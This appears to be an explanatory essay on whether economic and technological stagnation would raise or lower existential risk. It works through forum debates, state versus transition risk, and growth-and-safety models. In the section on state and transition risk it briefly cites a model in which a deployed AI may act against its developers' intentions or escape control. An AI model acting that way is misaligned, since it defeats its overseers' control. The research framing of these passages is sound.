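# How economic and technological stagnation would change existential risk

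## The question, and what stagnation means in it

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Economic stagnation is a long period in which output per person stops growing. It often goes together with technological stagnation, in which people stop developing new technology. Philosophers and economists who study existential risk disagree about how stagnation would affect the chance of such a catastrophe. Growth has brought nuclear weapons, and now more capable AI and biotechnology, but it has also paid for sanitation, hospitals and the telescopes that find dangerous asteroids. If growth stopped, humanity would avoid some future dangers but also miss out on some future protection, and it isn't obvious which effect would matter more.

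In September 2019, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) summarised an economic model in which existential risk rises as technology advances, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. On this model, even a short stagnation could deprive humanity of a large part of its future. Two months later, Issa Rice commented that he was confused about the whole topic and considered what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. As he understood the model, the annual risk would stay fixed, so the chance of extinction would accumulate over the millennium. His intuition was that the annual risk would instead fall to nearly zero and stay there, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

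Rice also ran the case in the other direction. Suppose a sudden boost carried civilisation to the end of growth in an instant. In the model, as he read it, the dangerous period would shrink so much that humanity would almost certainly survive, whereas Rice expected the leap itself to be very risky. He compared the puzzle to the old one about whether to walk or run through rain over a fixed distance, and then suggested a variant in which the raindrops hang motionless in the air. Someone who stops halfway in ordinary rain keeps getting wet. Among motionless drops, only moving forward makes anyone wetter. (Writers on existential risk use "state risk" for danger that builds up with every year spent at a given level of technology, and "transition risk" for danger that comes from introducing something new.)

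The replies narrowed the disagreement considerably. The commenter Alex HT accepted that risk might depend partly on how fast technology is changing, but doubted that a halt would make people safe, since nuclear war, climate change and biological risks would remain. He asked Rice whether he thought existing technology was nearly harmless or was assuming that safety research would continue during the freeze. Rice said he mostly thought existing technology was nearly harmless. He later withdrew "near zero" but maintained that the danger would fall. Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised the work, agreed that the model was a simplification, because the danger at any moment also depends on "experiments that might go wrong". But he guessed that most of the present danger comes from things that already exist, so a halt would remove only a small part of it. By the end, nobody in the exchange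 insisted that a freeze would leave the danger unchanged, but they still disagreed about how far it would fall and how much risk would accumulate over a thousand years at the lower level.

### Existential catastrophe, hazard rate and cumulative risk

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value, which nobody can escape. A dystopia must be permanent as well as terrible to count. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as an "endurable" global risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

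Some authors use "existential risk" more narrowly. *Extinction of the human species*, which reviews what could cause extinction and how likely it is, acknowledges the wider category but discusses only extinction risks. This choice can change whether stagnation seems good or bad, because stagnation might make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. If only extinction counted, that would be a clear improvement. Existential catastrophes can also be slow. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the example of climate change, where the most important harm may come long after this century.

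Comparing a stagnant world with a growing one requires a way to add up danger over time. Economists already have most of the tools for this. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh writes social welfare as the discounted sum of everyone's future wellbeing, with each moment multiplied by a survival term. That term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after extinction, so the loss is permanent, whereas in an ordinary disaster consumption falls and later recovers.

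The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate summed over the whole period. If H stands for that sum, the chance of getting through the period is

survival probability = e^(−H)

If the hazard rate stays at 1% per century for ten centuries, the sum is 0.10. Since e^(−0.10) is about 0.905, humanity has roughly a 90% chance of reaching the end of Rice's millennium. (Multiplying ten factors of 0.99 gives nearly the same result, 0.904.) At the same rate, the chance of survival falls to 50% after about 6,900 years and 37% after 10,000.

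Over a long enough period, any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe almost certain. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill uses a cautious figure of perhaps 500 million more years in which humans could live on Earth. At a constant 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long is effectively zero. Humanity can avoid this only if the hazard rate keeps falling, and falls fast enough. If it started at 1% per century and halved every century, the total risk would never exceed 2%, and humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. Much therefore depends on whether the hazard rate in a frozen world stays constant or keeps falling.

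A published estimate of risk "for this century" is cumulative over a hundred years, and most of that risk may fall in the later decades, when researchers expect technologies that do not exist today. As Trammell pointed out to Rice, readers can therefore infer little from such an estimate about the current hazard rate.

### What stops, and what carries on

People use "stagnation" for several quite different situations, and the hazard rate behaves differently in each. Leigh supplies a useful bit of notation here. He lets the probability of extinction depend on A, the stock of potentially dangerous capability, and D, the stock of defensive capacity. More A raises the danger and more D lowers it. If we treat his probability as a rate, we can write

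hazard rate = h(A, D)

Freeze both stocks and the hazard rate stays put, which is the flat line Rice saw in Aschenbrenner's model. To get the drop that Rice expected, we have to add a third ingredient, the speed at which A is growing:

hazard rate = h(A, D, speed of A)

The third term represents experiments that might go wrong and inventions nobody yet knows how to handle. When A stops growing, that term goes to zero, and the hazard rate immediately falls by the amount the term contributed. After that, the rate can change only if A or D changes. Rice and Trammell were in effect arguing about how big the third term is today.

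Output per person might stop growing because the workforce is ageing or energy has become expensive, while governments and companies might go on funding biology and computing. A would then keep rising. Rice's reason for expecting a safer world would no longer apply, and there would be no growing wealth that might have paid for more D. This could easily be worse than either a complete freeze or ordinary growth.

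Stagnation could instead mean that invention stops while existing technologies keep spreading and getting cheaper. Leigh's examples of dangerous biological capability include cheaper DNA synthesis and wider access to tacit know-how, and neither requires a new discovery. In Alex HT's account of Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from what people produce, on the view that understanding synthetic biology is harmless in itself while a great many laboratories making exotic organisms might not be. On that view, A can grow for decades after the last discovery. Alex HT also saw limits to this view, suggesting that once somebody knows how to build a certain kind of AI, the damage may be done whether there is one copy or a hundred.

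When people say that slower progress would be safer, they often mean a halt to dangerous technologies alone, with everything else still growing. This is hardly stagnation. In theory it is the best case, since A stays constant while D rises, but dangerous technologies are hard to separate from the rest. Leigh notes that better modelling can improve both vaccine design and pathogen design. Bostrom makes a similar point about nuclear physics. Engineers could use it only for reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but in practice it is very hard to have reactors without ever getting bombs.

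Alex HT suspected that Rice was imagining zero growth with continuing safety research. In this case, output stays flat, but people keep working on things like clean energy or better relations between the United States and China. D rises, and Alex HT thought that the hazard rate in Aschenbrenner's model could then decay to zero. He was less sure that a stagnant society would do this work. In his view, the effort people actually put into safety is what matters, and extra time does not help a society that is poor and reckless.

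In outright decline, output falls year after year. The dangers need not shrink with the economy, because A and D need not shrink together. Leigh proposes treating resilience as a form of capital, made up of institutions, monitoring systems, scientific safeguards and international agreements. Capital wears out without maintenance. Warheads need maintenance too, but published knowledge needs very little, so a society in decline could lose its disease surveillance long before it lost the knowledge of how to make pathogens.

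Rice's question concerns the full freeze, here called the frozen world, in which output per person and the technological frontier both stand still and no new dangerous technology appears. It is compared with the growing world, which is the same civilisation from the same date with growth continuing. Rice did not specify how much safety work goes on in the frozen world, or how far existing technologies keep spreading. Much of the disagreement about his question comes from people making different assumptions about these two things.

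"No new dangerous technologies" is an assumption in Rice's question, and a real stagnation might not satisfy it. Carl Shulman, in a criticism of Aschenbrenner's model that another commenter copied into the thread, argued that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however much people consume. He was thinking of rich societies, but the same fear would affect stagnant ones. According to Leigh's analysis of incentives, companies and states also have strong reasons to build up A, because capability brings profit or strategic advantage, and weaker reasons to build up D, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born. A stagnant country that had to cut its research budget would probably not cut weapons research first. An answer to Rice's question is therefore about a world in which dangerous research has really stopped, and flat GDP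 would be poor evidence that it had.

### When the freeze begins, and how long it lasts

Rice said his intuitions depended heavily on when growth stopped. A halt in 2020, when he was writing, worried him less than a halt just after somebody had invented something dangerous that did nothing for growth. The date of the freeze determines which risks the world is left with. Bostrom thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very rare species-destroying comet or asteroid impact. A civilisation that froze in 1900 would therefore have had a very low hazard rate, while one that froze in 1960 would have kept its nuclear arsenals. AI has advanced a great deal since Rice and Alex HT had their exchange, so a conclusion about a freeze in 2020 may not hold for one in 2026.

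The freeze date determines D as well as A, so a later date is not simply worse. A world that froze in 1960, for example, would have had nuclear weapons without the later asteroid surveys. When Bostrom was writing in 2002, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous asteroids and comets. In 2026, Leigh said that better detection had reduced the catastrophic risk from asteroids over recent decades.

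Duration also matters, because it affects whether the main effects come during the freeze or after it. A ten-year freeze adds little cumulative risk at any plausible hazard rate, and its main effects would come afterwards, when growth resumed and the postponed technologies arrived. The effect of a thousand-year freeze depends mostly on the hazard rate during it. The period over which risks are compared can even reverse the answer. Rice noticed that in one of Aschenbrenner's graphs, accelerated growth seemed to *raise* the risk of extinction over the first hundred years and improve safety only later, so someone with a hundred-year horizon could draw the opposite recommendation from someone with a thousand-year horizon.

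Over very long periods, a standstill could turn into decline without any further shock. Bostrom (2009) points out that human evolution, both genetic and cultural, has not stopped. Groups such as the Hutterites, who oppose birth control and regard large families as a sign of God's favour, grow faster than their neighbours. If the social and economic environment froze in its present state, he argues, population would eventually grow until it pressed against its resources, as Malthus predicted. With total output fixed or nearly so, output per person would fall as population rose.

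### When stagnation is itself the catastrophe

On one reading of the question, the answer is trivial because permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe by definition. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his four categories, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops far beyond its present state. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and end technological progress for good. Some other stable social arrangement might end it without a world government. Bostrom noted that many regions already struggle to build institutions that can support high growth, and that progress has often stalled or reversed in the past. The next steps in technology might also be too difficult, a possibility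 he called "technological arrest". In a 2013 paper he revised the scheme and made "permanent stagnation" a separate category, alongside extinction, for futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.

If permanent stagnation is by definition an existential catastrophe, a world that stagnates permanently has already suffered one. Its existential risk is 100%, and the definition alone settles how permanent stagnation changes that risk.

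One way to make the question a real one again is to suppose that the stagnation ends. Bostrom's scheme allows for this, since he counts global dark ages as endurable "provided they are transitory". The other way is to count only extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, and to treat an endless but comfortable plateau separately. Ord's description of dystopia as a world with little or no value leaves room for that, because it hardly fits a world of decent lives at the technology of 2026. His broader idea, that losing our potential means being stuck with a bad set of futures, does not exclude the plateau so clearly. A forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, recommends discussing extinction and stagnation separately, partly because extinction and collapse are bad on many more moral theories than stagnation is. That seems right for the present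 question, because the ethical question of whether it would be a tragedy for humanity never to settle the stars has no bearing on whether a freeze would make nuclear war less likely.

The border between temporary and permanent stagnation is less clear than either solution suggests. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes definitions based on the value actually lost from definitions based on the *expected* value lost. A thousand-year freeze from which civilisation eventually recovers is not an existential catastrophe on the first kind of definition. But if there was only a small chance of recovery when the freeze began, the expected value of the future fell steeply at that point, and on the second kind of definition a catastrophe may have happened then, even though things later went well. Bostrom added that if a good future has to include as many as possible of the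 people alive today, a delay long enough for nearly all of them to die would itself be an existential disaster, even if everything went smoothly afterwards. He noted that much depends on whether a good future does have to include them, and left that question unresolved.

### Stagnation as a risk factor

Stagnation can also matter by making other catastrophes more likely. Ord calls anything that raises existential risk an existential risk factor, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe directly. He suggests looking for such factors among things that put humanity, or its ability to make good decisions, under stress, and gives global economic stagnation as one example. He calls things that lower the risk existential security factors, and says prosperity may be one.

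Michael Aird, who has written a series of notes on Ord's book, objected in 2020 that this was too confident, though he called the point a nitpick and thought Ord was more likely than not right. He noticed that Ord hedged his claim about prosperity but not his claim about stagnation, even though the two are nearly mirror images. He also thought the relationship might not run in one direction, because more growth could protect us when growth is unusually low but increase the danger when it is already high. Elsewhere in the book, Ord discusses variables that behave like this and says that some of them need to be treated as a more complicated kind of factor. Aird would have used economic growth as an example.

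If Aird is right, evidence about one range of growth rates does not apply to another. Showing that 3% growth is safer than 10% would not show that zero growth is safer than 3%. It would be equally hasty to conclude, from the fact that recessions frighten voters and strain governments, that faster growth is always better.

I doubt that Ord and Rice contradict each other as much as they seem to, because they are probably thinking of different stagnations.

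Ord uses "stagnation" for the kind that real economies experience, in which governments are anxious, budgets are tight and new technologies still arrive. Rice uses it for a complete stop without those complications. Stagnation in Ord's sense could raise the hazard rate while stagnation in Rice's sense lowered it.

### Where stagnation might come from

One proposed cause of stagnation is that ideas are getting harder to find. If each advance takes more research effort than the last, steady growth needs an ever larger supply of researchers. Falling population is a second cause, and it worsens the first because fewer people eventually means fewer researchers. Aschenbrenner's model depends on population growth, which is presumably why Trammell proposed redoing the analysis with a growth model that does not. Bostrom's technological arrest is the limiting case of ideas getting harder to find, in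 which the next advances are so hard that no amount of effort can achieve them.

AI affects both causes. Software that can do research can also be copied, so the supply of research effort would no longer depend on the number of people. Speaking in May 2026, Leigh listed faster AI-assisted research among the capabilities that worried him. AI has advanced so quickly this year that a general standstill in the near future from a lack of ideas or people looks unlikely.

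Stagnation is not ruled out. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that predictions about AI's effect on society rest heavily on assumptions about the long-run path of technology that technical expertise alone can't settle. Even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the most confident of the optimists they discuss, accepts that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, so his case for unending acceleration needs a new technology to take over each time. Rapid progress since the paper came out is evidence for the optimists, but progress can also be very fast shortly before it levels off.

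The remaining possibility is deliberate restraint. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first, which makes voluntary restraint harder just when people think it matters most. A successful agreement would probably target particular technologies and let the rest of the economy grow, so it would not produce Rice's frozen world. Stopping the whole frontier for centuries would take something closer to Bostrom's world government, with enough surveillance to prevent anyone from defecting. Any reduction in extinction risk would then come with a regime that nobody could remove.

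## Risk from existing technologies and risk from inventing new ones

Rice and Trammell did not determine how much of current existential risk comes from existing technologies and how much comes from inventing new ones. Whether halting technological development would reduce the risk depends largely on this split.

### State risk and transition risk

The EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and transition risk (also called step risk) to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a state risk because, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The total risk from a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. So there is some reason to leave a risky state quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a risky transition.

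One can tell the two kinds of risk apart by asking whether a danger would keep accumulating if technology stood still. The danger from nuclear arsenals fairly clearly would, because the warheads would remain and each year would bring another chance of a false alarm or a crisis that got out of hand. This is a state risk, although inventing the weapons also involved a step risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that was over within moments of the test. A state risk can also change while technology stays the same, as the chance of nuclear war does when relations between governments improve or worsen.

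The first AI system beyond human ability is harder to classify. If it would either escape control almost immediately or never do so, the danger is a transition risk. But Gan (2026) models two dangers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI development. Training a stronger model is risky because nobody yet knows its properties, and keeping a model in use is risky because each further month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. A freeze just before such a system arrived would avoid both dangers, while a freeze just after would be too late to avoid the transition risk and would leave the state risk in place.

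A laboratory method that spreads slowly fits neither group well. Suppose a team publishes an easier way to alter viruses, and the method takes thirty years to reach ten thousand laboratories. Most of the danger comes after the invention, so the risk is best treated as a state risk in a state that is still changing. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the much-revised successor to the 2019 model that puzzled Rice, defines technology broadly enough to cover this case. Its measure of technology includes how widespread the ability to engineer pathogens is, so technology keeps advancing until the method has finished spreading.

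The wiki entry suggests that most existential risk is transition risk. It argues that natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks are much larger and tend to be transition risks. I don't think this argument is strong. Nuclear arsenals are human-made and are mostly a state risk, and the slow-spreading laboratory method shows that biological risks can be state risks too.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post written for a reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. The post also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all potential civilisations from getting that far. If the obstacle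 lies ahead of us, it is probably not a runaway AI, because a runaway AI could spread visibly through space too. Amodei concluded that other dangers, especially those that come before advanced AI, deserve more weight. Even if she is right, the obstacle could lie in a technology we already have or in one we have yet to invent. The obstacle may also be behind us, perhaps in the origin of life.

### If the danger comes from the technology people already have

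Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model that has no safety policy. In it, A is the overall level of technology, including vaccines as well as pathogens, whereas Leigh's A measures only dangerous capability. The hazard rate depends only on A and is above zero at every level of A. Technology rises without limit, and the chance of surviving is again e^(−H).

The useful trick is to add up the hazard by technology level instead of by date. Imagine technology as a staircase. The risk people take on each stair is the hazard rate there multiplied by the number of years they spend there. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and they stay for 50 years, that stair adds 0.05 to H. If they climb twice as fast, they stay for 25 years and it adds 0.025. With very small stairs, the sum becomes an integral:

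H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Since the formula divides by this speed, advancing faster through any range of technology lowers the risk incurred there, and a sudden jump past the range avoids that risk.

This explains the result that Rice found odd, that a sudden jump to the end of growth makes humanity safer. The year after the jump may well be more dangerous than the year before it, but people would have passed through that technology level anyway, and the jump lets them skip the risks on the way there. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related argument for growth, that faster progress brings larger annual risks but fewer years of risk before people are rich enough to put safety first.

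If technology stagnates, it stays at one level forever with a constant hazard rate, so catastrophe is eventually certain. In a later simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year to match a figure from the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, a stagnant world would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% of surviving a thousand years and roughly 1 in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand.

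This argument against stagnation depends on what growth would have achieved. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero at higher levels of technology, the growing world is doomed as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if it is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period with much safer technology beyond it. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this hypothesis without defending it.

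If there is no safe technology ahead, a stagnant world could easily last longer than a growing one. At a constant hazard rate, the average wait for a catastrophe is one divided by that rate, so it is 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and 100,000 years at 0.001%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that stagnation at a low level of technology could keep the hazard rate arbitrarily low, and that growth could shorten civilisation's life expectancy if the risk never goes away.

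They also consider a disaster that sets the world back to 1924 technology. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation again. With enough repeats, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable. This is a good argument against repeated collapse, but it does not apply to a world that reaches 1924 technology and stays there, because that world never develops nuclear weapons.

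The model also assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up or stops together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this fails. In it, the hazard rate is A multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), which falls over time however fast technology advances. The factor might represent improving treaties and institutions. If A grows like the square root of (1 + t), total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t) or faster, total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

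If A stays frozen at its starting value of 1, total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37%, so the frozen world is the safest of the three. The numbers are not empirical estimates, but the example corresponds to Alex HT's suggestion of zero growth with continuing safety work. In the first model, stagnation makes catastrophe certain only because safety stops improving when technology does.

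### If the danger comes from invention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity will remain vulnerable to black balls until it has much stronger powers of prevention and global governance.

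If technological progress stopped, nobody would invent new dangerous technologies, but the existing ones would remain. Nuclear weapons, for example, were once a new invention and have been a state risk ever since, meaning that the total risk grows the longer they exist. Comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn is therefore a good argument that stopping would avoid new dangers, but it gives no reason to think that people would be safe afterwards.

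The economist Charles Jones published a "Russian roulette" model of technology in 2016 and later used much the same structure for AI. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the 2016 model, each proportional increase in technology carries the same risk, whether it takes one year or fifty, and standing still carries none. Jones found that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people become richer, a planner acting for society would raise technology to some finite level and then stop for good, because further gains would not be worth the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this result is fragile, because in their more general model stopping is best only when the parameters take exactly the right values.

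Their general model also lets the speed of invention affect how dangerous each invention is. Without any safety policy, it is

hazard rate = c × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

where c sets the overall scale. The exponent α (alpha) determines whether more advanced inventions are riskier than earlier ones. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the annual danger responds to speed. If ζ is above zero and invention stops, dA/dt is zero, and so is the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore write that complete stagnation is "always the safest path of all" in this model.

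Slowing down is more complicated. Adding up by technology level means dividing by the speed again, so the total is

H = ∫ c × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

The exponent has dropped from ζ to ζ − 1 because faster invention raises the risk per year but reduces the number of years needed to get through the same inventions. If ζ equals 1, as in Jones's model, these effects cancel out and speed doesn't change the total risk. Faster invention raises the total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1.

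Dangerous experiments might carry more risk when run at the same time than in sequence, for example because regulators have no time to learn from one before the next begins. That would put ζ above 1. They might instead carry less risk when run together, which would put ζ below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what follows in each case but do not estimate which is correct. They add that precautions complicate the matter, because some, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, can reduce the danger from many biological experiments at once, while others, such as safety equipment, are needed in every laboratory.

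### Slowing down is not the same as stopping

Suppose there are ten inventions left to make and each carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe at the present speed. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If people stop after five, it is 0.98^5, or about 90%. The table shows what happens if they make all ten at different speeds.

| Speed of invention | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
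|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| Present speed | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Twice the present speed | 87% | 82% | 67% |

If ζ is 2, inventing at half speed is exactly as safe as stopping after five inventions. If ζ is 1, slowing down by any amount makes no difference in the long run, because people still make the same ten draws, only later. If ζ is 0.5, slowing down increases the risk, even though stopping would still be safe. Someone could therefore consistently believe that a complete halt would be safest and that a slowdown would be worse than carrying on at the same speed.

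Slowing invention and stopping it differ less over a limited period. If inventions came once every 200 years, a civilisation would make only five in Rice's millennium, and for those thousand years it would be as safe as one that planned to stop after five. Later generations would face the risk from the remaining inventions. Claims that slowing down "does not reduce the risk" usually refer to risk over all future time, so they need not persuade someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries.

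### Break-even time

So far, the only risk in this example has come from the moment of discovery of each of the ten inventions. Suppose existing technologies also pose a background risk of 0.1% a year, which the last five inventions would have ended. These might include better vaccines and a reliable way to prevent accidental nuclear war. For simplicity, assume all five would have arrived at once.

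By stopping after five, the frozen world avoids five risks of 2%, which together add about 0.101 to cumulative hazard. But it keeps the background hazard, which adds 0.001 every year. After about 101 years, its cumulative hazard exceeds the growing world's.

This is the break-even time, meaning how long a frozen world can last before its cumulative risk equals that of the growing world. When growth would bring all its danger early and then remove the background hazard completely, the calculation is easy:

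break-even time = risk avoided by stopping ÷ annual hazard in the frozen world

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| No change | 101 years |
| The last five inventions take 50 years, and the background hazard ends only with the last | 151 years |
| Safety work in the frozen world halves the background hazard every century | 174 years |
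| The last five inventions would have removed only half the background hazard | 202 years |
| The background hazard is 0.01% a year | 1,010 years |
| Safety work in the frozen world halves the background hazard every 50 years | Never |
| The last five inventions would not have reduced the background hazard | Never |

A background hazard of 0.01% a year is about 1% per century, the rate used earlier to illustrate Rice's millennium. A thousand-year freeze carries nearly the same risk as growth at that rate, but much more risk than growth if the rate is ten times higher. Two people who agree about the risk of every new invention could therefore still disagree about the freeze, because one thinks existing technology is ten times as dangerous as the other does.

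Growth might also make the world much more dangerous before making it safe. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* considers a world where the risk is low now and growth means "climbing the risk mountain" first. Suppose the frozen world's hazard rate is 0.01% a year, while the growing world would face 0.5% a year for a century and then become perfectly safe. The growing world has a 61% chance of surviving that century. The frozen world's chance of survival takes about 5,000 years to fall to the same level. Growth gives better odds only over longer periods than that, and no government has ever planned that far ahead.

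All these comparisons assume that the freeze has not yet ended. If it ends after 101 years and people then make the same five inventions, they will have faced both the background risk and the invention risk. Their chance of surviving both is about 74%, compared with 82% if they had never paused. In this example, a temporary freeze is therefore worse than no freeze, unless people use the time to make later inventions safer.

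A 20-year freeze adds 0.02 to cumulative hazard, which it would offset by reducing the risk of each of the last five inventions from 2% to about 1.6%. That seems achievable. A 101-year freeze would have to make those inventions completely harmless just to offset the hazard it adds. Gan makes the same general point about AI. A pause stops the risk from new steps, but the risk from existing systems continues, so the extra time is valuable only if safety research during the pause produces protection.

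### The risk-minimising growth rate

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider both kinds of risk together in the December 2025 version of their paper. They object that other economists have studied the trade-off between growth and safety in models where stagnation is perfectly safe, as it is in Jones's. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth can bring both more consumption and less risk.

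2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, quotes a passage that gives the conditions more exactly. Permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments. If experiments become disproportionately more dangerous as their pace rises (ζ above 1), faster growth increases transition risk, and growth can be too fast. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate remains above zero.

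A simplified version shows where this comes from. Let v be the speed of progress, with 1 as the present speed, and suppose a fixed series of inventions leads to permanent safety. At the present speed, the journey would involve a total state risk S and a total transition risk T. With ζ equal to 2,

H = S/v + T × v

Going slower increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when v is the square root of S/T, which is above zero for any S above zero, however small. As v approaches zero, the first term grows without limit because people spend longer and longer exposed to the state risk before reaching safety.

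The risk-minimising rate can be positive and still be much slower than today's. If S is 0.01 and T is 0.20, it is about 22% of the present rate, and slowing down to it raises the chance of survival from 81% to 91%. If the two values are swapped, it is about four and a half times the present rate. Knowing that the risk-minimising rate is positive is therefore very little help in deciding whether the world should now speed up or slow down without also knowing how S compares with T and the value of ζ.

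The simplified version also assumes that the series of inventions leads to safety and that risk is added up over all future time. If the inventions don't lead to safety, stopping may be the best option. The safest rate of invention can also be zero if risk is counted only over a limited period. In the example with ten inventions, a civilisation that had made the first five and cared only about the next 80 years would be safer if it stopped there, even though existing technology was already dangerous.

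2PM concludes that slowing progress usually increases the total probability of civilisational failure and that speed is the only way to reduce exposure. This goes further than the passage it quotes, which allows that growth can be too fast. If the world is already growing faster than the risk-minimising rate, slowing down would make it safer.

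## Whether wealth buys safety

Growth can be better than stagnation in the long run only if the world eventually becomes much safer, and it isn't obvious why it would. If technology has raised existential risk over the past century, more technology might raise it further. The best-known reason for optimism, from economics, is that people pay more to stay alive as growth makes them richer. If that is right, stagnation would leave humanity able to destroy itself but too poor to do much to prevent it.

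### From higher incomes to lower risk

Aschenbrenner explained the argument to general readers in a 2020 essay for the magazine Works in Progress. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives. Their lives also get better, so they lose more by dying. Both changes make them willing to spend a larger share of their income on protection, and with enough protection the hazard rate falls.

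A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so at first its risk rises as the economy grows. Later, as safety spending catches up, the risk falls. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a hypothesis in environmental economics that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air. Aschenbrenner called stagnation "the most dangerous choice of all". On the Kuznets view of risk, a society that stops growing near the top of the curve remains at that level of risk.

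He cited the Covid pandemic, then under way, as evidence that wealth changes priorities. In 1918, American restrictions lasted about a month on average, though the flu was arguably deadlier than Covid and killed younger people. In 2020, people put much of ordinary life on hold. Wealth is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the internet also let many people work from home in 2020, which made staying there far easier.

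*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also predicts that richer societies will "pivot to safety", and finds the standard models consistent with data, including data on health care. But people who buy health care benefit from it themselves, whereas much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to others, as Leigh noted. A society could therefore spend heavily on hospitals and still neglect extinction risk. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this problem in the essay and cited climate change as an example of the world handling it badly.

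### The model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple version in their 2024 paper. Here A, the level of technology, is also the most that society could consume if it spent nothing on safety. A planner chooses what fraction x of this to consume:

consumption = A × x

The rest goes on safety. That includes direct spending, such as watching for new diseases, and consumption that people forgo because the planner bans a dangerous way of producing something. The hazard rate is

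hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

where c sets the overall scale. The exponent α determines how quickly better technology raises the danger if x stays the same. The exponent β determines how much safety a sacrifice buys. If β is 2, giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard rate by 19%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. This is a deliberately unfavourable assumption for growth. They also assume that β is larger than α. Writing C for consumption and replacing x with C ÷ A shows why that matters:

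hazard rate = c × C^β ÷ A^(β−α)

If people hold consumption constant and put all further gains into safety, the hazard rate falls as technology improves. If β were no larger than α, they could keep reducing the risk only by cutting consumption toward zero.

The remaining parameter is γ (gamma), which describes how fast the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. When consumption is C, one more unit is worth C^(−γ). If γ is 1.5 and people become four times richer, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much as before. An extra 1% of income is worth half as much as before, because 1% is now four times as many dollars.

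The planner gives up consumption until a further 1% would cost as much as the safety it buys. The cost is in proportion to C^(1−γ). The gain is β times the hazard rate times V, the value of civilisation's future, with later years discounted. Once safety spending has begun, therefore,

hazard rate = C^(1−γ) ÷ (β × V)

If γ is above 1, giving up 1% of consumption hurts less and less as people get richer, while V rises towards a ceiling. So the planner keeps buying safety, and the hazard rate falls exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite.

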